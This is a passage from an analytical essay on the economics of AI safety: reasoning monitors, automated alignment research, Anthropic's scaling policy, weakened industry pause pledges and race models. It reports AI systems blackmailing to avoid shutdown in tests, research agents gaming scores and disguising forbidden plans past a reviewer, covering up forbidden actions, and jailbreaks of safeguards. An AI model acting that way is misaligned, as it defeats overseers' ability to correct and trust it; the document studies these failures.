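None of this would work with a model that could not tell harmful answers from harmless ones, because it would be learning from its own mistakes. A later Anthropic experiment suggests how much this judgement matters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude on examples of good advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested how often it did things like blackmail someone in fictional scenarios. The rate was about 1 per cent when Claude had first rewritten the example answers to fit its constitution, and 19 per cent without the rewriting.

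Developers who want a model to supervise training have to make it trustworthy first, because capability is necessary but not sufficient. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the training examples instead of the more powerful Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. In a related experiment, they chose training examples using the model that scored answers in Anthropic's feedback training. This worked worse than a simple instruction to filter out bad behaviour, probably because the scoring model was bad at judging how an AI agent should act.

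The ability to monitor models' written reasoning is closer to a pure by-product. Developers trained reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering because this helps with hard problems in mathematics and programming. A person or another model can also check those steps for signs of misbehaviour. If an agent that is supposed to repair a program writes that it will delete the failing test instead, a monitor can stop it before it acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers invest in this kind of monitoring alongside other methods, though it will miss some misbehaviour. They also warned that it was fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

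Newer models show less of their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning, which came with greater capability, can also disappear. Keeping reasoning readable may then become a safety technique with its own alignment tax. For example, if a developer could cut the cost of running a model by a fifth by letting it reason in a compressed form that nobody can read, readable reasoning would no longer be free, because keeping it would mean giving up that saving.

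The possible loss of one technique can also prompt work on another. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand fully how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now puts more effort into tools that could help within about 18 months, including ones that monitor a model's internal activity directly. One reason is concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. The technical-opportunity account predicts that research follows what has become possible. This shift was partly a response to the risk that reading a model's written reasoning might soon stop working, so concern about the harm must have played a part.

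### AI systems as safety researchers

Better models could do safety research, which would make many safety techniques easier to develop. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested this on real research problems.

The study from April concerned how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. A weak model plays the part of the people. It labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

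**PGR = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)**

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 means the strong model scores 64.6, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4. Anthropic reported that two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days, and that nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the models being trained were small, and the gain disappeared in production, according to The Decoder.

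*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the broader August study, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying hidden instructions. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote up a new training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agent tried again.

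Chen and colleagues took several precautions against misleading gains. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Each method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on three to five tests. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by gaming a single test.

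The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours closed between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for exploiting loopholes in a task) of the gap to a perfect score. In all ten cases, it also improved results on a test that the agents did not know about. The gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them. However, the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 attempts. Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the best method works. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say it was not a direct comparison,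 and they see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and one researcher working an eight-hour day would cost $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the computing used to train and test the models.

A monitoring system and a follow-up review found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the program that reviewed proposals by disguising it. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying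 hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

A further experiment in the August study matters because the April result had failed to carry over to a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that was used to measure its success, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

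These results mostly concern the cost of developing a technique, and only for failures that someone can already measure. Agents have no measure to improve if a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Anthropic says that automating well-specified problems would free its researchers to work on vaguer ones. That would help with the harder problems only if the company kept paying people to work on them.

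### How far alignment training carries over

The work needed to make a model safe also depends on how well its safety training generalises. If training against one kind of misbehaviour prevents others, a developer can train the model once and be protected in situations that nobody foresaw. Otherwise, the developer has to repeat the training for every new use of the model.

In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but it didn't cover Claude's new ability to send emails and use other tools by itself.

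Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI always behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data, to about 1 per cent.

Training on advice matched that result with one twenty-eighth of the data. In these examples, the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, so it never has to resist temptation itself. This training also improved behaviour in a wider audit, whereas training on scenarios like the tests had not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

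Training on documents can have a similar effect. In one experiment, texts about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related work that Anthropic published the same month, two models received identical alignment training but ended up with different values, because they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

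By December, Lindsey was writing that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found, mostly on smaller models, that some methods generalise much better than others, and who said they could not rule out dangerous behaviour their tests had missed. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. For now, a developer should probably expect to fund new safety work whenever its models start doing a new kind of job.

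### Is safety keeping pace?

Capability also creates many of the dangers that safety techniques are supposed to prevent. For example, a model can blackmail someone by email only if it can use email. Ren and colleagues found that knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks rose almost in step with general capability, and they reject the idea that AI becomes safer just by becoming more capable.

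A lower failure rate is therefore not enough to guarantee less harm. Suppose a new model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000, compared with one in 10,000 for its predecessor, but people use it for 50 million tasks a day instead of one million. The number of harmful acts then rises from 100 a day to 500. Each act may also do more damage, because the new model is more capable.

Safeguards have improved on one of the few measures that extend across model generations. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the time its AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations. That is about a 40-fold increase, although the institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. The improvement probably came from safeguards that developers chose to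 build rather than as a by-product of capability, since more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak in the 2024 data, and protection still varied between companies.

To distinguish safety improvements due to capability from those due to deliberate safety work, developers could publish results from the same safety tests for each model before and after its safety training. If the "before" results improved from one generation to the next, the cause would be greater capability. A growing difference between the "before" and "after" results would suggest better safety techniques. The tests would have to include questions that developers had never seen. Ren and colleagues also recommend that anyone who designs a new safety test report its correlation with capability.

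Measuring whether people are safer requires data on harm from real use. The most useful figure would be the number of serious incidents per million tasks, together with the total number of tasks and the severity of each incident. Companies would have to use the same definitions and report every case. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has not done this.

Incident counts miss dangers that have not yet caused harm, so researchers should also track how long after a model gains a dangerous ability its developer has a safeguard that withstands a fixed amount of expert attack. For blackmail in Anthropic's tests, the delay was about six months, from the release of Claude 4 in May 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. With comparable dates for hacking, biological weapons and escape from test environments, researchers could tell whether the delay is growing or shrinking, but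 nobody appears to publish these dates in a consistent form.

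## How much does mission commitment explain, and does it last?

Nobody can observe *m*, the mission term in the adoption inequality, but outsiders can look for cases in which the other reasons to act were weak. If a developer starts safety work that no customer wants, no law requires and no product needs, demand probably isn't the reason. The developer might be committed to the mission, but might also just be curious, since scientists study many things that nobody has asked for. The evidence for mission commitment is therefore strongest when the developer kept going after the work became expensive.

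### Interpretability, from research to use

Engineers first looked inside neural networks to make them work better. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University made pictures of what each layer of an image-recognition network responded to, noticed flaws in a leading design and built a more accurate version. Some demand also came from outside. In 2017 DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a programme on "explainable AI", partly so that soldiers could judge when to rely on a system's advice. But such users mostly needed to know the reason for a single decision, such as why a program had flagged a particular photograph.

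Interpretability research aims to work out the procedures a neural network has learned. Chris Olah led much of the early work at Google and OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic in 2021. In 2020 his team at OpenAI described small "circuits" inside an image network, including one that recognised cars by looking for windows above wheels. OpenAI sold no image-recognition product, and no law required anyone to understand a network this well. Olah had expressed concern about safety before the circuits work, in a 2016 paper on AI accidents written with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and others. But he had been making pictures of networks even earlier, and curiosity could explain much of what he did.

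Mission commitment more convincingly explains who paid for the research. Nolan (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Its interpretability researchers published an analysis of very small language models in December 2021, more than a year before the company released its chatbot, Claude.

Practical uses came later. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of concepts inside a version of Claude that customers were using, but the main public result was a demonstration model that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. In September 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company used interpretability to look for signs that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Companies began paying for interpretability at about the same time. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, helped the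 Japanese company Rakuten detect personal data in messages to its AI agents.

Other drivers of interpretability work began to take over from mission commitment around 2024 and 2025, when better methods made large models easier to study and developers needed to check models that might be hiding something. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists interpretability as part of the checks the company intends to make on models that can automate research.

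Mission-funded research deserves less credit than this history might suggest. Google now protects Gemini from misuse with probes, and academic researchers were using simple probes by 2016. Rakuten's filter did use sparse autoencoders, which owe more to Anthropic's ambitious research. Without that research, companies would probably still have low-compute detectors for known problems, but fewer ways to look for problems nobody had thought of.

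### A policy of conditional promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented attempt to turn mission commitment into a rule. The company published it in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework of this kind. Large language models did little more than chat at the time, but Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the policy's third version that it wanted to prepare for risks that did not yet exist and could emerge quickly.

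The policy used "if-then" commitments. If a model gained a specified dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a specified set of safeguards ready or pause development and release. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger filters and better protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic called these safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It left level 4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what more capable models would require.

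A company can easily make a promise like this, but keeping it becomes hard when a model approaches a threshold and managers want to release it. Founders who worry about harm can use such a promise to bind a larger organisation whose later recruits may worry less, and Anthropic hoped that its policy would do this. The idea came partly from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was promoting similar policies at the time. This fits the mission account, since METR had no AI model to sell and no law yet required such policies.

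### The weapons filters

Anthropic credits the policy with leading it to develop filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. One filter reads the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) also describes slower checks it was planning in October 2024, in which a cheap model might skim conversations and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model. The company began using its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

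These filters are good evidence of mission commitment because the other reasons to adopt them were weak. Customers rarely pay for refusals that protect other people, and one version of the filters increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24 per cent in tests Anthropic published in early 2025. No European or Californian legal duty on severe risks applied yet in May 2025. Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution, without being certain that its model had passed the threshold.

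Anthropic could see the European rules coming, however, and a terrorist attack planned with Claude would have ruined its reputation. It is also hard to tell what the policy itself added. The claim that the policy led to the filters comes from Anthropic itself, and a company that cared enough to write the policy might have built them anyway. The policy could still have helped by giving the engineers a deadline.

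### How rivals came to copy the policy

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Some companies also built their own filters against biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a success for what it calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pressures others to match it.

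Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this pressure can work through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, mission commitment at one company can change a company that has none, because both compete for the same researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but cautions that candidates may praise the practice because they think it will help them get a job at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

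Governments were also pushing for safety frameworks. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Anthropic's policy gave rivals something to copy and showed that a developer could operate under it, but political pressure probably accounts for much of the timing.

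### Dropping the pause commitment

The policy became less strict as models approached its higher thresholds:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Version 1.0 commits Anthropic to pause if required safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
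| May 2025 | Version 2.2 exempts more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the pause commitment |
| April 2026 | Version 3.1 makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause |

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment is a collective action problem. If it stopped to build safeguards while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. By its own account, Anthropic cares about harm as much as before, but a pause by one company would prevent too little harm to justify the downsides. The company concedes in version 3.4 that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but considers that situation likely enough to prepare for.

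Its other reasons are more practical. The thresholds were ambiguous, since Claude could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but no one was sure that it would help an amateur make a weapon. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards that later levels might require were beyond any single company. RAND, an American research institute, judged in a report that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

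Williams and Freund also report a less obvious justification. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Suppose a company's tests suggest a 40 per cent chance that a model has passed a threshold, and declaring it would trigger filters that cost $20 million. The company will declare if it values the harm the filters would prevent, if the model is dangerous, at more than $50 million. If declaring would instead trigger a $2 billion pause, that value has to exceed $5 billion. Staff then have a strong reason to read ambiguous evidence as reassuring.

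Events in early 2026 show why this worried people. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. On 10 February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The people judging whether Opus 4.6 had passed the old threshold worked for the company that would have had to write the safety case. None of this shows that Anthropic misjudged the model, and it published a report on the model's risks anyway.

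Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the weapons filters as a firm commitment but makes protection against theft by hostile states a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The goals are not binding, but the company intends to grade itself on them publicly.

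At first Williams and Freund disliked the change, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny, perhaps including that of regulators, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and defends going ahead will attract less attention. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They thought Anthropic could have made more firm promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. The company still sets those goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of most of its reports.

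They came to see the revision more favourably because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and they preferred that it be honest if it wasn't going to. They also valued the new risk reports, which can cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. No other leading developer explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

So far Anthropic has met some of its non-binding goals. It had planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026. This suggests that a goal can motivate work without being binding, but the evidence is modest because the company chose the goal and judged the result itself.

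### Weaker pledges across the industry

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios took the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

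Version 3.0 cannot have caused all of this. OpenAI allowed itself in April 2025 to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and Anthropic's policy had included a similar clause since 2024. All four companies faced the same competition, which could have led each to make the same change independently.

A developer can also pause without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress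 by January.

It is too early to tell how much the delay will cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, adding about $70 billion to the value of a company worth roughly $1 trillion. Investors may have thought a safer model would sell better, or they may have been reacting to something else. The delay also followed months of public criticism. More than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer.

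Anthropic still accepts weaker limits when acting alone than it thinks all developers should accept together. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The company's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current, so Anthropic had not restored its promise to pause.

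### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. No customer had asked for this research, and such systems did not exist, so the promise looked like strong evidence of mission commitment.

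The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the final total. It was also unclear how much the team should get each year.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI may have increased its spending on other safety work in the meantime, but nobody outside the company could check whether it had kept this promise.

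Some of the research survived. In December 2023 the team published the method of training a strong model on a weak model's labels, and Anthropic, which Leike had since joined, used it in 2026 to test whether Claude could do safety research. Anthropic itself began with a similar departure from OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan that its seven founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, though some also mentioned personal conflicts.

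Researchers have since left Anthropic for the same reason. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns and later spoke at the protest outside its offices. Mission commitment may therefore last longer in people than in the companies that employ them. This helps research survive, since people can take it to a new employer, but it helps less with a product's safeguards, because the product stays with the company they leave.

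### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the American military is better evidence that a company will accept a loss, because the Pentagon made its threats before Anthropic decided. Claude had been running on the government's classified networks since June 2024. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "any lawful use", according to *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. The Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude and to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term it had never before applied to an American firm. Anthropic still refused to remove its safeguards against two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

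The government carried out both threats. Anthropic lost its contract on 27 February, and the label followed on 4 March. The company said this had cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before its shares went on sale, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel label under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the main label by two votes to one.

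The refusal also brought Anthropic customers. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes how Claude became the most popular app in the United States and how some people on social media called for a boycott of ChatGPT because OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon deal. Anthropic's revenue later passed $30 billion, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*, but it might have grown faster without the dispute. Judging the company's motive also depends on what it expected when it refused, and it could hardly have counted on a rush of new users to make up for lost government business.

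Anthropic had some practical reasons to refuse. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a failure in battle would have harmed the company as well as its victims. Its refusal was also narrow, since it wanted to keep selling to the military for other purposes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements". OpenAI's deal included limits similar to those Anthropic had asked for, so the dispute cannot have been only about those limits.

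Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment three days before it lost the contract. It gave up one promise and kept another in the same week, so no single level of commitment describes it well. It could turn down one customer, even a very large one, and still keep up with its rivals, but a long pause might have made it fall behind. The refusal also kept Claude out of the two uses Anthropic objected to, whereas the company believed a pause would achieve little unless others joined.

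### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules?

Sceptics doubt that safety is a motive at all. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, treats Anthropic's reputation for ethics as a brand that shareholders will make harder to maintain. Businesses like suppliers that seem responsible, and a company can profit from warning about a danger if that makes its product sound powerful. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not.

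The marketing explanation works best for things customers can see, such as essays, policies and a public quarrel with an unpopular opponent. It is weaker for the early interpretability research, which few customers would have understood, and for filters that make a model more expensive to run. But a good reputation depends partly on real work, so a company might also pay for some safety work that customers can't see, to avoid being exposed as a fraud.

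Critics also accuse Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that hurt its competitors. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that the company was pursuing "regulatory capture". The theory is reasonable in general, because laws based partly on Anthropic's own policy should be cheaper for Anthropic to obey than for its rivals.

The details of those laws fit the accusation less well. California's law puts most of its duties on the largest developers, not on the start-ups that Anthropic might want to keep out of the market. Amodei also argues that complying with new AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should usually be free to go further than a federal law. A company seeking convenient rules would normally ask for the opposite. The rules Anthropic supports could still burden large rivals that are less prepared, so self-interest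 may explain part of its position.

### Staff who accept lower pay

A company may also benefit financially from its employees' commitment. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied biologists who were finishing postdocs and had several job offers. Firms that allowed their researchers to publish offered the same scientist, on average, 25 per cent less than firms that did not.

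Stern found this discount only by comparing offers made to the same person. Suppose an outstanding scientist is offered $120,000 for a job that doesn't allow publishing and $90,000 for one that does, while an average scientist is offered $80,000 and $60,000. If the outstanding scientist takes the job that allows publishing and the average one doesn't, the publishing firm pays $10,000 more, even though each scientist would have to give up a quarter of the higher offer to publish.

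If AI researchers value safety work in the same way, a company could fund it even if its owners didn't care about harm. For example, if 200 researchers would each accept $100,000 a year less to work somewhere with a serious interpretability team, the company would save $20 million a year, which could pay for much of that team. The employees would bear the cost. This may help explain why interpretability grew at companies even though customers barely noticed it. However, Stern's scientists wanted to publish, not to protect strangers, and some may have accepted lower pay because publications would help them get better jobs later.

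By late 2026 few people at Anthropic appeared to be making a financial sacrifice. Its 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The average was about $44 million each, though the distribution is surely very uneven. At that average, a safety decision that lowered the share price by 10 per cent would cost an employee $4.4 million on paper. Wealth could also make people more independent, because someone with millions in savings can afford to resign in protest. But non-founders could sell at most a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the company.

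Anthropic tried to protect its mission from these pressures through its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests against a social purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of its seven directors. However, the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether a model was safe enough. The structure protects the mission better against outside investors than against the founders, so the mission still depends heavily on what the founders want.

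### The chemical industry's attempt

The chemical industry shows what can happen when companies promise to behave well and nobody punishes them for failing. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the main American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the industry's bad public image. Five years earlier, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members agreed to follow codes on pollution and safety.

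King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other chemical companies in a sample of about 1,500 firms, taking account of each plant's size and what it made. Members reduced their pollution, but more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the programme cost companies little and had no means of enforcement (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

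Lenox's later paper discusses several ways such programmes can fail. The worst polluters have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they may be especially keen to join. Once they have the label, they can neglect the work it requires. Companies outside the programme can also benefit without contributing if it improves the whole industry's reputation. Members' slow progress is consistent with the first two problems, but it doesn't prove that joining made any firm worse, because members may have differed from other firms in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

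AI safety frameworks are less exposed to some of these problems. Each developer publishes its own policy under its own name, so a careless company can't hide as easily behind a careful one. Anthropic's filters also go well beyond what a company would need for a respectable label. But the industry's pause pledges had the same weakness as Responsible Care, because companies judged their own compliance. Four of the best-known companies softened their pledges and paid no fine.

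The trade journalist Nick Basta reports that Responsible Care eventually required outside audits. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but the company's most ambitious safety goals remain voluntary. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework that the law requires, but it may not be able to enforce stronger promises made in a different document.

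## Does competition between developers help or hurt safety?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because it feared that less careful rivals would lead AI development. Competition can also encourage spending on safety, as when Tsoy's travel agencies bought extra safety data to win customers from one another. The effect depends largely on what developers are competing for. Safety work delays a developer that has to be first, but it may increase sales for one that has to impress cautious customers.

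### Racing for a single prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

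When more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though the average payoff from winning is negative. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had competed, so it might as well try to win.

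An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If they choose differently, the fast one has a 75 per cent chance of winning the race. Otherwise, their chances are equal. The winner's system causes a catastrophe 10 per cent of the time if the winner was careful and 20 per cent if it was fast. A winner that avoids catastrophe earns 100. If there is a catastrophe, both developers suffer the same loss, whoever caused it.

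| A developer's choice | Its rival's choice | Expected result if a catastrophe costs it 100 | Expected result if a catastrophe costs it 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 35 | −5 |
| Fast | Careful | 42.5 | −27.5 |
| Careful | Fast | 5 | −65 |
| Fast | Fast | 20 | −60 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get an expected payoff of 20 each, although they would get 35 if both were careful. Promising to be careful would be a mistake, because the rival would still race and the developer that kept its promise would get only 5.

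When a catastrophe means a loss of 500, winning a fast race is worth 80 − 100 = −20. A developer with a fast rival still does slightly better by racing (−60) than by being careful (−65). Dropping out would be even worse (−100) if the rival stayed fast, because the developer would face the same 20 per cent risk with no chance of the prize.

But at this cost, a developer does best to be careful if its rival is careful. If one developer can credibly commit to going slowly, the other gains by slowing down too, and each developer's payoff rises from −60 to −5. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a credible commitment to slower, safer development can make competitors slow down. In the example, this commitment works only if a catastrophe costs each developer more than 200.

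A third developer makes restraint harder. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 250. If there are two careful developers and one speeds up, its expected result falls from 20 to about 16. If there are three, its expected result rises from 5 to 8, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and its own choice has less effect on the total risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the simple kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and at high levels only restraint is. The example above has the same pattern, with boundaries at 200 and 700.

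Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about lost profits, but note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Mission commitment, the *m* in the adoption inequality, could therefore slow a race when several developers have it, even if it would achieve little at just one.

Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. If a company can improve a model privately for months before releasing it, it can build a large lead before rivals respond. California's claim that OpenAI had not disclosed most of its containment incidents suggests that outsiders may know little about a developer's internal models.

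Better monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing for good but may doubt that their rival ever will. If trust is very low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news of a rival's decision can make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait until the other has stopped. An early stop becomes stable again only when news travels quickly enough.

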